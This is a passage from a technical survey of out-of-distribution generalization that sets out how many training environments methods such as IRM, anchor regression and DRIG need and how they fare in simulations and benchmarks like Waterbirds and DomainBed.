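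Suppose some model has an error of at most 5% in every training environment, the error threshold for passing is 10%, and the model class has VC dimension 111, as linear classifiers with 110 features do. With 1,000 environments, finding a model that passes in all of them takes on the order of 4.4 million labelled examples in the worst case over classes of that dimension. If the model may fail in 1% of the environments, about 440,000 examples are enough, and this number stays the same as environments are added. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. One of the algorithms picks a training environment at random, draws a small batch from it and records which models do badly on the batch. It repeats this many times and returns a model that did badly least often.

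This reduces only the number of labels needed. The number of environments still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the 1% allowance adds to the failure rate in new environments. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* describes a similar trade-off for a learner that looks for features shared by many tasks. The paper's bound on the number of examples needed per task falls as tasks are added, if the complexity of the shared search grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

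Extra data cannot replace environments. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the average loss of ERM in new environments. For typical model classes, the gap to the best model shrinks as

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mE}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt E}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per environment. Only the first term falls as $m$ grows. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the second term is necessary, but the lower bound of order $G/\gamma$ holds even if the learner knows each training environment's distribution exactly.

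### Rare environments and other distributions

A model that fails in only 1% of environments can still fail in the ones where failure does the most harm. If 1% of hospitals are rural, a model can fail in every rural hospital and still meet a 1% limit. A random sample of 300 hospitals contains three rural ones on average, and about 5% of such samples contain none.

Parulekar and colleagues give an extreme case. In a chain of 20 variables, the first always equals 1. Each of the others copies the one before it unless an intervention sets it to 0, which happens with probability one half. The target follows the last variable. A single 0 carries through to the end, so in almost every environment the target averages 0 and the best coefficient on the first variable is 0. The first variable therefore looks invariant, but its coefficient becomes 1 when there are no interventions, which has a probability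 of 1 in 524,288. Even after 10,000 random environments, the chance of having seen this case is only about 2%. A guarantee for most new draws can hold without covering this case, unlike a guarantee for all environments.

The bounds also assume that deployment environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. If the model is used mainly in rural hospitals, the 1% limit no longer applies. Hospitals that share data are rarely a random sample, since they tend to be large and well funded. Procedurally generated game levels fit the assumption better, because a program draws each level at random.

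In a simulation with seven variables, Parulekar and colleagues trained on interventions that set the values of three. Most feature subsets that looked invariant stayed invariant in most new interventions of the same kind. Fewer stayed invariant when the new interventions randomly flipped the signs of the causal weights.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu don't assume that environments come from a common distribution, and they get only a relative guarantee. Their learner does about as well in any new environment as the worst model that passes in all the training environments. If one of those models predicts from colour, and the relationship between colour and the label reverses in the new environment, the guarantee allows an error of almost 100%.

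### Why the linear lower bound still holds

In the linear Gaussian model, a theorem shows that IRM gives weight to a spurious feature when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions. That weight does harm when the spurious correlations reverse, which may be very unlikely. Suppose every environment, in training or later, is one of the first two from the earlier two-dimensional example. IRM's partly spurious predictor is right 91% of the time in both, so it will be right 91% of the time in every new draw. A reversal would cut its accuracy to 56%, but it never happens under this distribution.

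If reversals are common, random sampling does not reduce the number of environments needed. With 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, linear classifiers have VC dimension 111, so the general bound for a failure rate of 10% is above 1,000 environments even without its constants and logarithmic factors. That is about ten times the 101 or 102 that IRM needs, because the general bound assumes nothing about how the environments are related. The general bound falls below the linear threshold only if the domain shattering dimension is small, as when the models perform similarly in all the environments the distribution can produce.

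## What is guaranteed when training shifts only some features, and only so far?

When the training environments shift only some of the features, anchor regression can protect a linear model against larger shifts in the same directions. It does not protect against shifts in other directions, and it can make the damage from them worse. Fully excluding spurious features requires a minimum number of environments, but this guarantee does not. The number of environments only limits how many directions the guarantee covers.

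### The causal model and the objective

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, start from a linear causal model with observed features $X$, a target $Y$, hidden variables $H$ and an anchor $A$. An anchor is a variable that acts on the system from outside, so that nothing in the system affects it. It can be a date, a measured quantity or simply the label of the environment. The model is

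$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+MA.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the causal effects among the variables, $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $A$, and $M$ describes which variables the anchor shifts and how strongly. All variables have mean zero over the pooled data. A new environment replaces $MA$ with some other shift $v$ and leaves $B$ and the noise unchanged.

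Econometricians use an outside variable that affects $Y$ only through $X$, called an instrument, to estimate causal effects. An anchor may also act directly on $Y$ or $H$. The data then no longer determine the causal effects, but they still contain enough information for robust prediction.

Keeping $B$ fixed rules out changes in how strongly a feature depends on the target, such as the reversal of colour in the digit problem. In the Gaussian latent model with balanced classes, the two class means cancel and every environment has the same overall mean, so anchor regression with environment labels as the anchor would detect no shift and return the least-squares predictor.

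Let $r=Y-b^\top X$ be the prediction error of a linear predictor with weights $b$, and let $P_Ar$ be the part of this error that a linear regression on $A$ can predict. Anchor regression minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the environment label, $P_Ar$ is the average error in each environment. The first term is then the variance of the error within environments, and the second penalizes average errors that differ from zero. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and three of its values give familiar methods:

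- At $\gamma=0$, only the variation within environments counts. This is the same as removing the anchor's effect from $X$ and $Y$ before the regression, which statisticians call partialling out.
- At $\gamma=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared loss, so the method is least squares.
- As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the average errors must be as small as possible. The solution tends to that of instrumental-variables regression, provided that solution is unique.

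For any $\gamma$, one can solve the problem by multiplying by $\sqrt\gamma$ the part of the data that the anchor predicts, then running ordinary least squares on the resulting data.

An example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows why a value of $\gamma$ between the extremes can be best. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $X$ is $A+H$ plus noise, and $Y$ is $X+2H$ plus noise, where $H$ and both noises have variance 1. The coefficient on $X$ is 2 with partialling out, 1.67 with least squares, and 1, the true causal effect, with instrumental variables. In a new environment where the anchor's contribution to $X$ is 1.8, their mean squared errors are 6.24, 4.66 and 5.00, respectively. Anchor regression with $\gamma=1.8^2=3.24$ gives a coefficient of 1.38 and an error of 4.24. The causal coefficient has the same error under any shift of $X$, but for a shift of this size that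 error is higher than anchor regression's.

### The robustness theorem

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every choice of weights $b$, the anchor objective equals a worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v[r^2],$$

$$C^\gamma=\big\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalue. The set $C^\gamma$ is a filled ellipsoid of shifts. The training shifts determine its shape, and its width is proportional to $\sqrt\gamma$, so $\gamma=9$ covers shifts three times as large as $\gamma=1$ does. Minimizing the objective gives the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case loss over the shifts in $C^\gamma$.

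The proof relies on the system being linear, which makes the prediction error under a shift $v$ equal to $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$, where the vector $w$ depends on $b$ and $B$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w^\top v)^2$. In training, $w^\top\varepsilon$ is the part of the error that the anchor can't predict, and its average square is the first term of the objective. The anchor predicts the rest, $w^\top MA$. The largest value of $(w^\top v)^2$ over the ellipsoid is $\gamma$ times the average square of $w^\top MA$, which is the second term.

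The ellipsoid has no width in directions in which the training data never shift. If the anchor always shifts two variables together in the ratio 1 to 2, the guarantee covers only shifts in that ratio, however large $\gamma$ is. When environments serve as anchors, $E$ environments span at most $E-1$ directions, the same limit as for ISR-Mean. Five hospitals can therefore give a usable guarantee for up to four directions, even if the features could shift in 100.

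Anchor regression isn't a method for finding causes, even with a very large $\gamma$. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb point out in *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) that instrumental-variables regression on environment labels requires more environments than features, and requires the shifts to act only on the features. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which anchor regression with environment labels does not approach the causal coefficients as $\gamma$ grows. The causal coefficients also aren't always the right target. In another example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, where the shift acted on a hidden variable, predicting with the true causal effect was worse than least squares at every shift size.

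### Protection against one shift can increase exposure to another

Suppose $Y$ has variance 1 and affects two features:

$$X_1=Y+A+N_1,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

The noises $N_1$ and $N_2$ and the anchor $A$ also have variance 1, and all of these variables are independent. For example, there could be two environments of equal size, with $A=1$ in one and $A=-1$ in the other. The anchor shifts $X_1$ but never $X_2$.

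With weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, the prediction error is $(1-b_1-b_2)Y-b_1A-b_1N_1-b_2N_2$, and the anchor predicts only the term $-b_1A$. The objective is therefore

$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1+\gamma)\,b_1^2+b_2^2,$$

and its minimum is at

$$b_1=\frac{1}{3+2\gamma},\qquad b_2=\frac{1+\gamma}{3+2\gamma}.$$

The table gives the squared loss in training and in two new environments. In the first new environment, $A$ is fixed at 4. In the second, $A$ varies as in training but $X_2$ shifts by 4, which adds $16b_2^2$ to the loss.

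| $\gamma$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Loss in training | Loss with $A=4$ | Loss with $X_2$ shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.96 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 4.25 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

The method works well against the kind of shift present in training. At $\gamma=16$, which covers shifts of $X_1$ up to 4, the loss with $A=4$ is 0.49, compared with 1.00 for least squares. But as the penalty reduces the weight on $X_1$, the weight on $X_2$ rises to replace the information about $Y$ that $X_1$ provided. If $X_2$ shifts by 4, the loss is 2.96 for least squares and approaches 4.50 as $\gamma$ grows, whereas predicting zero for every input gives a loss of 1.

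Both features are effects of $Y$, so neither is safe if shifts can be arbitrarily large. But in training, $X_2$ has exactly the same relation to $Y$ in both environments, so an invariance test would accept it.

### The best achievable risk when some directions are unseen

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method could do in this situation. In their model, environment $e$ adds a shift $A_e$ to the features alone:

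$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi.$$

The coefficients $\beta^*$ are the same in every environment, and so is the joint distribution of the noises $\eta$ and $\xi$, which may be correlated with each other. One reference environment has no shift. A direction is seen if the mean or variance of the shift along it is nonzero in some training environment. Directions orthogonal to all seen directions are unseen.

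Subtracting the reference environment from another one shows what the data can determine:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]-\mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0]=\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^*.$$

The right-hand side involves $\beta^*$ only along directions in which $A_e$ moves. Adding any vector in the unseen directions to $\beta^*$, and adjusting the noise correlations to match, gives another model that fits the training data equally well. In the two-feature example, the data can't show whether $X_2$ is only an effect of $Y$ or also influences $Y$ with a coefficient of, for example, $-0.5$. The difference matters only when $X_2$ shifts. A shift of 4 would leave $Y$ unchanged in the first case and lower it by 2 in the second.

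A predictor's worst-case loss over test shifts therefore depends on facts that the training data don't contain, and in this sense the robust risk is only partially identified. Kostin and colleagues deal with this by taking the worst case twice, over the test shifts and over all the models that fit the training data. The result would be infinite if $\beta^*$ could be arbitrarily large, so they assume that its length is at most some number $C$. The test shifts may have strength $\gamma$ in the seen directions, with a shape given by a matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$, and strength $\gamma'$ in the unseen directions that form the columns of a matrix $R$. The worst-case robust risk of a predictor $\beta$ is then

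$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^S-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^S-\beta)+R^0(\beta).$$

Here $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that the data determine, $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^S\|^2}$ is the maximum length of the rest of $\beta^*$, and $R^0(\beta)$ is the loss in the reference environment. The formula depends only on the training distributions and the analyst's assumptions, so each predictor has a definite worst-case risk, and no method can guarantee a risk below the lowest of these.

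For anchor regression, this risk grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate $(C_{\ker}+u)^2$, where $u$ is the length of anchor regression's weights along the unseen test directions. Above a certain value of $\gamma'$, the best possible rate is $C_{\ker}^2$, and the best predictor gives those directions no weight. For smaller unseen shifts, the best predictor gives those directions some weight, and anchor regression becomes optimal as $\gamma'$ tends to zero.

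In the two-feature example, suppose that $C=0.5$, that $X_1$ shifts as much as in training ($\gamma=1$), and that $X_2$ may shift by up to 4 ($\gamma'=16$).

| Predictor | Weights on $X_1,X_2$ | Growth rate in $\gamma'$ | Worst-case robust risk | Loss in training | Loss with $X_2$ shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.81 | 13.4 | 0.40 | 2.96 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma$ without limit | 0, 0.50 | 1.00 | 16.5 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
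| Worst-case robust predictor | 0.33, 0 | 0.25 | 4.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The worst-case robust predictor relies on $X_1$, which has shifted in the training data, and ignores $X_2$, which hasn't. Anchor regression does the opposite. We can judge the risk of using $X_1$ from the training data, but we have to assume the worst case for $X_2$. This raises the training loss from 0.40 to 0.67. In this example, ignoring $X_2$ is optimal if it may shift by more than about 1.15, although the theorem's general threshold corresponds to a shift of about 2.8. Most of the remaining risk of 4.7 comes from the possibility that $X_2$ influences $Y$, and no choice of weights can remove that part.

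To apply this to real data, Kostin and colleagues first estimate the seen directions from differences in means and covariances between environments. They then run anchor regression with a very large $\gamma$ and estimate $\beta^S$ as the part of the solution that lies in the seen directions. Finally, they minimize the risk formula with these estimates in place of the true values. The analyst still has to choose $C$ and $\gamma'$, which can't be determined from the training data.

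### Experiments with unseen shifts

Kostin and colleagues first simulated data with 15 features and seven environments. One environment was the reference, and the other six each had a random mean shift of length 1, so the training shifts covered six directions and left nine unseen. When the test data shifted only in seen directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor stayed nearly constant as the shift grew, while the error of least squares rose steadily. When the test data also shifted in two unseen directions, the error of every method rose, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the worst-case robust predictor.

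This simulation favours the new method because Kostin and colleagues gave the method the true strength of the unseen shifts and chose the unseen part of $\beta^*$ to be as harmful as possible.

Their second experiment is a fairer test. It used measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells, some from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Each of 28 genes served as the target, with the three genes most strongly related to it as features. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three feature genes was suppressed. The test data contained new cells with the same gene suppressed, cells with one of the other two feature genes suppressed, or a mixture. Repeating this for each target's three feature genes gave 84 training sets.

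When the test cells had the same gene suppressed as in training, anchor regression was among the best methods, but it did worse than least squares once a third of the test cells had a different gene suppressed. The worst-case robust predictor had a lower error than the other methods when some or all of the test cells had a different gene suppressed, and its lead widened as the share of those cells grew. The result is encouraging because these data need not follow the linear model, but it comes from one dataset with three features per problem.

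### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Shen and colleagues extend it to shifts that also change variances, in a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). Its objective compares the squared loss $R^e(b)$ in each environment with the loss in a reference environment:

$$R^0(b)+\gamma\sum_ew_e\big(R^e(b)-R^0(b)\big),$$

where the weights $w_e$ add up to 1. At $\gamma=0$ this is least squares in the reference environment, and at $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. If environments differ only in their means, the method is the same as anchor regression.

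Let $S^e$ be the matrix of average products of the noise terms in environment $e$, including any shift. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case loss over all new noise $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_ew_e(S^e-S^0).$$

With two environments, anchor regression covers one direction of mean shift. DRIG can cover every direction if the second environment adds variation to every variable. Similarly, ISR-Cov can find all the spurious features by comparing two covariance matrices.

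In the two-feature example, suppose a second environment of equal size adds independent disturbances of variance 2 to both features. The added variance averages 1 per feature over the two environments, and DRIG gives each feature the weight $1/(3+\gamma)$. At $\gamma=16$ the weights are 0.05, and a shift of 4 in $X_2$ gives a loss of 0.85, compared with 4.25 for anchor regression. But the model's loss is already 0.81 without any shift, because protecting against shifts in both useful features leaves it making little use of either.

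The theorem requires a reference environment in which the noise is no larger in any direction than in the other environments. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition, under which a group of mildly disturbed environments can replace the reference. Neither version helps with a feature whose mean and variance never change. Kostin and colleagues show that DRIG's risk grows with unseen shifts just as anchor regression's does.

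### Choosing $\gamma$

Sometimes the choice of $\gamma$ doesn't matter. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if partialling out and the limit of large $\gamma$ give the same coefficients, every value in between gives them too. If some predictor also has an average error of zero for every value of the anchor, the loss of this common solution is the same under all shifts in the seen directions, however large. The two-feature example fails the first condition, because its weights go from $(0.33,0.33)$ to $(0,0.50)$.

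When the choice does matter, $\gamma$ represents a belief about how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. Without data from the new environment, Shen and colleagues leave this to expert judgement. If a new hospital can supply patient measurements, even with few outcomes, they use those measurements to set $\gamma$.

If the features, target and anchor are jointly Gaussian, the anchor objective also equals a quantile of the loss across values of the anchor. Minimizing it with $\gamma = 3.84$, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, minimizes the 95% quantile of the loss. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this rule with real data. They recommend cross-validation, holding out whole environments and choosing $\gamma$ to minimize a high quantile of their losses. They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington,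 with the weather as features and the day as the anchor. The Gaussian rule gives a $\gamma$ of 2.7 for the 90% quantile of daily loss, but the best value was about 2, which reduced that quantile by 10% compared with least squares.

Cross-validation can only test shifts that occur in the data. In the two-feature example, $X_2$ would not shift in any held-out environment, so an analyst worried about large shifts of $X_1$ could choose a large $\gamma$ without detecting the risk from a shift in $X_2$.

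Small samples also limit the penalty. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, notes that sampling noise inflates the estimated square of each environment's average error. If every environment has $n$ examples, the effective value of $\gamma$ can't exceed $n$, whatever value the analyst sets.

A single $\gamma$ works poorly when large shifts are rare, because the penalty averages over environments. In one of Londschien's examples, 90% of the training data shift by 1 unit in one direction and 10% shift by 3 units in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so anchor regression needs $\gamma\ge10$ to cover the rare shift, and it then also guards against larger shifts than necessary in the common direction. Londschien replaces the average squared error with the average over the worst-shifted fraction of the data. If that fraction is 10%,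 $\gamma=1$ covers the rare shift. The guarantee still covers only combinations of shifts seen in training.

### Nonlinear models

The anchor objective can be written for a nonlinear model by replacing $b^\top X$ with any function of $X$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues did so in 2019 and conjectured that the method would behave much like the linear one, but had no theorem. The linear proof does not carry over because a shift no longer adds a fixed amount to the prediction error. The penalty also would not rule out the ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because it depends only on the average error in each environment.

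Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, say that the guarantees hold for linear models, including ones built on a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs, but not for their own version, which uses decision trees. They argue that trees at least extrapolate conservatively, because their predictions stay constant outside the training range. They tested the linear and tree-based versions on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents, predicting circulatory failure, kidney failure and two related blood measurements. The anchor penalty improved predictions in new databases, most in those least like the training data, such as a children's hospital.

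The theory alone would not have predicted this. The main experiments excluded the three most unusual databases from training, which left six. If each database is one environment, six expose at most five directions of mean shift, while each task has 100 to 200 features. The new hospitals may have differed from the others mainly along those few directions, or the penalty may help for reasons the linear theorem doesn't capture.

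Londschien's version for rare shifts also worked with nonlinear models. He trained linear models, trees and a neural network to predict New York taxi fares from about six million trips in July 2019, using 261 pickup zones as environments. He then tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For all three kinds of model, concentrating the penalty on the worst-shifted zones while lowering $\gamma$ reduced the error in the worst tenth of the test data, at about the same average error.

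## Do the predicted numbers appear in experiments?

The predicted numbers of environments appear almost exactly in simulations that follow the linear theory. Benchmarks on real images and text rarely test these predictions, because nobody knows how many spurious dimensions such data have and most comparisons keep the number of environments fixed. An experiment that tests them has to vary the number of environments while the spurious dimension stays known, or at least constant.

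### A simulation of the threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked their theorem on data from the Gaussian latent model, with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, but the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. They ran IRM five times with different spurious parameters and tested it in new environments, with the spurious means either left as drawn or reversed.

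With up to six environments, IRM performed much like ERM in both tests, so it failed badly when the means reversed. With seven or more, it behaved like the optimal invariant predictor. This matches the theorem's threshold, except that a few runs succeeded with six.

In the simulation, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned, and Rosenfeld and colleagues searched for one setting that worked reasonably in all five runs. The simulation shows that IRM can succeed above the threshold, but someone without test data from reversed environments might not find the right setting.

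### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of small problems for comparing methods. Three of IRM's inventors worked on it. By default, each problem has five invariant and five spurious dimensions, and a second version of each problem mixes the features with a random rotation. At test time, the spurious features are shuffled among the examples, so they carry no information about the target. An "oracle" trained on data with the spurious features already shuffled gives the best achievable error.

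In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested their two subspace methods, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, on the classification problems. They varied the number of environments from 2 to 10, with 10,000 examples in each, and repeated every experiment with 50 random seeds. They also added a version of one problem in which the spurious variance differs between environments, because ISR-Cov needs such a difference.

| Problem | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov | IRM |
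|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, equal variances | Matches the oracle from 6 environments | Its variance assumption fails | Gets close at about 6, needs more to match |
| Small margin, unequal variances | Matches from 6 | Matches from 2 | Much the same as with equal variances |
| Cows and camels | Matches with few | Matches from 2 | Does worse than ERM |

The two small-margin problems closely follow the Gaussian latent model, and the theory predicts their results well. ISR-Mean needs $d_s+1=6$ environments and ISR-Cov needs two, as their theorems predict. IRM should also need six when the variances are equal. Aubin and colleagues report that it approaches the best possible error with about six, while Wang and colleagues report that it needs more than six to match the oracle.

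ISR-Mean matches the oracle with six environments of the same size, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the missing accuracy. IRM has to minimize a non-convex objective with a finite penalty by gradient descent. Aubin and colleagues also chose each method's settings by measuring error on held-out data from the training environments, which favours keeping the spurious features.

The cows-and-camels problem is a poor test of the predicted number of environments. All five spurious features depend on a single background, grass or sand, so their class means move along only one direction. Effectively only one spurious dimension matters, so the ISR methods' success with few environments is unsurprising.

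IRM fails on this problem for a different reason. With three environments, its error rates were 43%, 50% and 42%. A model that followed the shuffled background and ignored the animal would have exactly these error rates. The animal features are 100 times smaller than the background features, so a model needs very large weights to use them, which gradient descent is slow to reach.

### Why two environments were often enough for IRM

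The remaining unit test is a larger version of the regression that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM. IRM had an average squared error of 11.2 with only three environments, compared with 13.4 for ERM and 10.4 for the oracle. The sufficient condition of Arjovsky and colleagues would require more than seven environments for a featurizer of rank five. Aubin and colleagues found that adding spurious dimensions while keeping three environments did not hurt IRM here, though it hurt every method on the small-margin problem.

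A short calculation explains the difference. In the regression problem, only $\sigma^2$, the variance of the causes and of the noise in the target, changes between environments, while the noise in the spurious features always has variance 1. Let $v$ be the weights of a linear predictor and $v_s$ the part of them on spurious features. The predictor passes IRM's rescaling check in an environment if

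$$\sigma^2 q(v)+\|v_s\|^2=0,$$

where $q(v)$ is the same in every environment. If the equation holds for two different values of $\sigma^2$, both terms must be zero, so $v_s=0$. Two environments therefore exclude every spurious feature, whether there are five or 500.

No combination of the spurious features can pass the invariance check here, because their noise stays fixed while everything else grows or shrinks together. In the Gaussian latent model, each environment has a new mean vector with $d_s$ free coordinates, so the number of environments needed grows with $d_s$. The coloured digits, the other well-known early success, have only one spurious feature, so even the linear theory requires just two or three environments. The early experiments don't contradict the theory, because their environments varied in too few ways to reveal the problem.

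### Feature matching with few environments

Chen and colleagues ran a harder simulation, with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, random spurious covariances, and 1,000 examples per environment. They varied the number of environments from 3 to 15 and reversed the spurious means at test time. Their method, iterative feature matching, had the highest accuracy at every number of environments. CORAL, a popular feature-matching method, was second, and both needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

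This experiment supports the claim that matching distributions reduces the number of environments needed. It doesn't test IRM's threshold, which would be at least 33 environments here, more than twice the largest number used. It also can't show that the number needed grows logarithmically, because the number of spurious dimensions never changed.

In this simulation, using a separate group of environments in each round, as the theorem requires, worked almost as well as matching all of them in every round. The main benefit of separate groups was therefore less computation.

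The second experiment by Chen and colleagues used images of handwritten digits with an extra row of 28 noise pixels. In training, the noise was correlated with the digit, and the covariance of the noise depended on the environment. At test time, the noise was unrelated to the digit. Matching features at several layers of a neural network worked better than matching only at the last layer, provided the layers became narrower. Chen and colleagues cite this experiment as further evidence of lower environment complexity, but it always used 12 environments, so it can only show which method was more accurate with that number.

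### Waterbirds and pretrained features

Wang and colleagues also applied their methods to trained neural networks, keeping the network's features and replacing only its last layer with a classifier fitted by ISR. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the two environments are photographs with water in the background and photographs with land in the background. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

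| Network and original training | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, reweighting of rare groups | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-50, GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CLIP, ERM on the last layer | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |
| CLIP, reweighting on the last layer | 82.5% | 85.1% | 83.3% |

The improvement from 62.9% to 82.5% is large, and average accuracy also rose, from 86.7% to 90.5%. The ERM network had evidently learned useful features of the birds, even though its classifier relied too much on the background. Similar gains appeared on two other datasets. In a hair-colour recognition task where gender was the spurious feature, ISR-Cov raised an ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 79.7%, though average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.1%.

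However, GroupDRO, which trains the network to do well on its worst group, reached 90.8% without ISR. GroupDRO needs group labels, which is a drawback in practice, and ISR can work with fewer. With environment labels for only 10% of the training images, ISR-Mean still raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy to 73.4%.

These results don't confirm that two environments are enough for real images. The environments were defined by the spurious feature itself, the background, so comparing them isolates it almost perfectly. Two hospitals would differ in many ways, and nobody would know in advance which differences mattered. Wang and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training the original networks, and measuring that accuracy requires examples where the usual correlation fails.

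In theory, ISR-Cov needs fewer training environments than ISR-Mean. But on ERM-trained features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, ISR-Cov gained only 3 points while ISR-Mean gained 19. One possible reason is that the features violate the assumption that all spurious variances change together, though the experiment did not test this.

### DomainBed and its successors

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a common set of datasets and tuning rules for comparing methods. Earlier papers had often tuned their own method more carefully than ERM. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the finding, IRM and related methods did not consistently outperform ERM under equal conditions.

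Newer results for IRM on the same datasets look similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for a ResNet-50 network. For each test, the network is trained on all environments except one, such as sketches or a particular wildlife camera, and tested on the one left out.

| Dataset | Training environments | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
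|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3 | 83.8% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| OfficeHome | 3 | 66.6% | 58.2% | 66.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 3 | 47.2% | 38.7% | 43.8% |
| DomainNet | 5 | 41.6% | 30.6% | 39.2% |

These datasets have three to five environments and probably many spurious dimensions, so under the linear theory we would not expect IRM to find the invariant features. But these results don't test the threshold, because each dataset has a fixed number of environments. They also don't show how much ERM relies on spurious features, because a model that uses them will score well if the left-out environment preserves most of the correlations seen in training.

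*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for ERM's success. Nastl and Hardt had found, on 16 tabular datasets, that models using every available feature did better in new environments than models restricted to causes of the target. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden variables that affect both the features and the target. For example, the rules and conditions that affect who receives food stamps differ between US states, and the data may not record them.

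If the distribution of such a hidden variable changes, the relation between the observed features and the target can change too. In a simulated example, the target rose with the observed feature inside each environment but fell with it in a regression on the pooled data. IRM, risk extrapolation and GroupDRO produced a similar error. Giving the model summary statistics of each environment, such as the feature's mean, recovered the correct direction. When the observed features contain no sufficient invariant predictor, IRM cannot find one, however many environments are added. A feature that IRM would discard may also be useful because it carries information about the hidden variable.

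Nguyen and colleagues also question whether one set of features should be invariant across all environments. They divide a network into six "experts" and align each expert's features only across the environments it handles. On PACS, the same network structure without alignment reached 89.1%. Aligning features across all environments lowered this to 87.1%, while their selective method raised it to 90.9%. The selective method averaged 66.2% over the four datasets, compared with 61.9% for ERM with the same kind of pretrained transformer.

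### Neural networks with more environments

Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of training environments from 3 to 17 in one experiment, which compared their method with CORAL on rotated and coloured digits. The training environments differed in the digits' rotation and in how often colour disagreed with the label. In the test environment, colour was unrelated to the label. Label noise limits any model that ignores colour to about 75% accuracy.

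| Training environments | CORAL, weak penalty | CORAL, strong penalty | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

All the methods were at chance with three environments, and most still were with five. The jump in accuracy at seven, an apparent threshold, may have little to do with matching features. Across the full range of colour settings, colour disagrees with the label 45% of the time on average. Pooling enough of these environments therefore makes colour almost useless, even to ERM. The experiment doesn't include an ERM curve, which would show how much of the improvement comes from pooling.

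The later decline is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring invariance across more environments forces the model to discard useful information, and the larger decline under the strong penalty supports this. But they kept total training data fixed. With 17 environments, each had less than a fifth as many examples as with three, so the estimates that CORAL compares were noisier. This trade-off doesn't arise in the linear theorems, which assume unlimited data in every environment.

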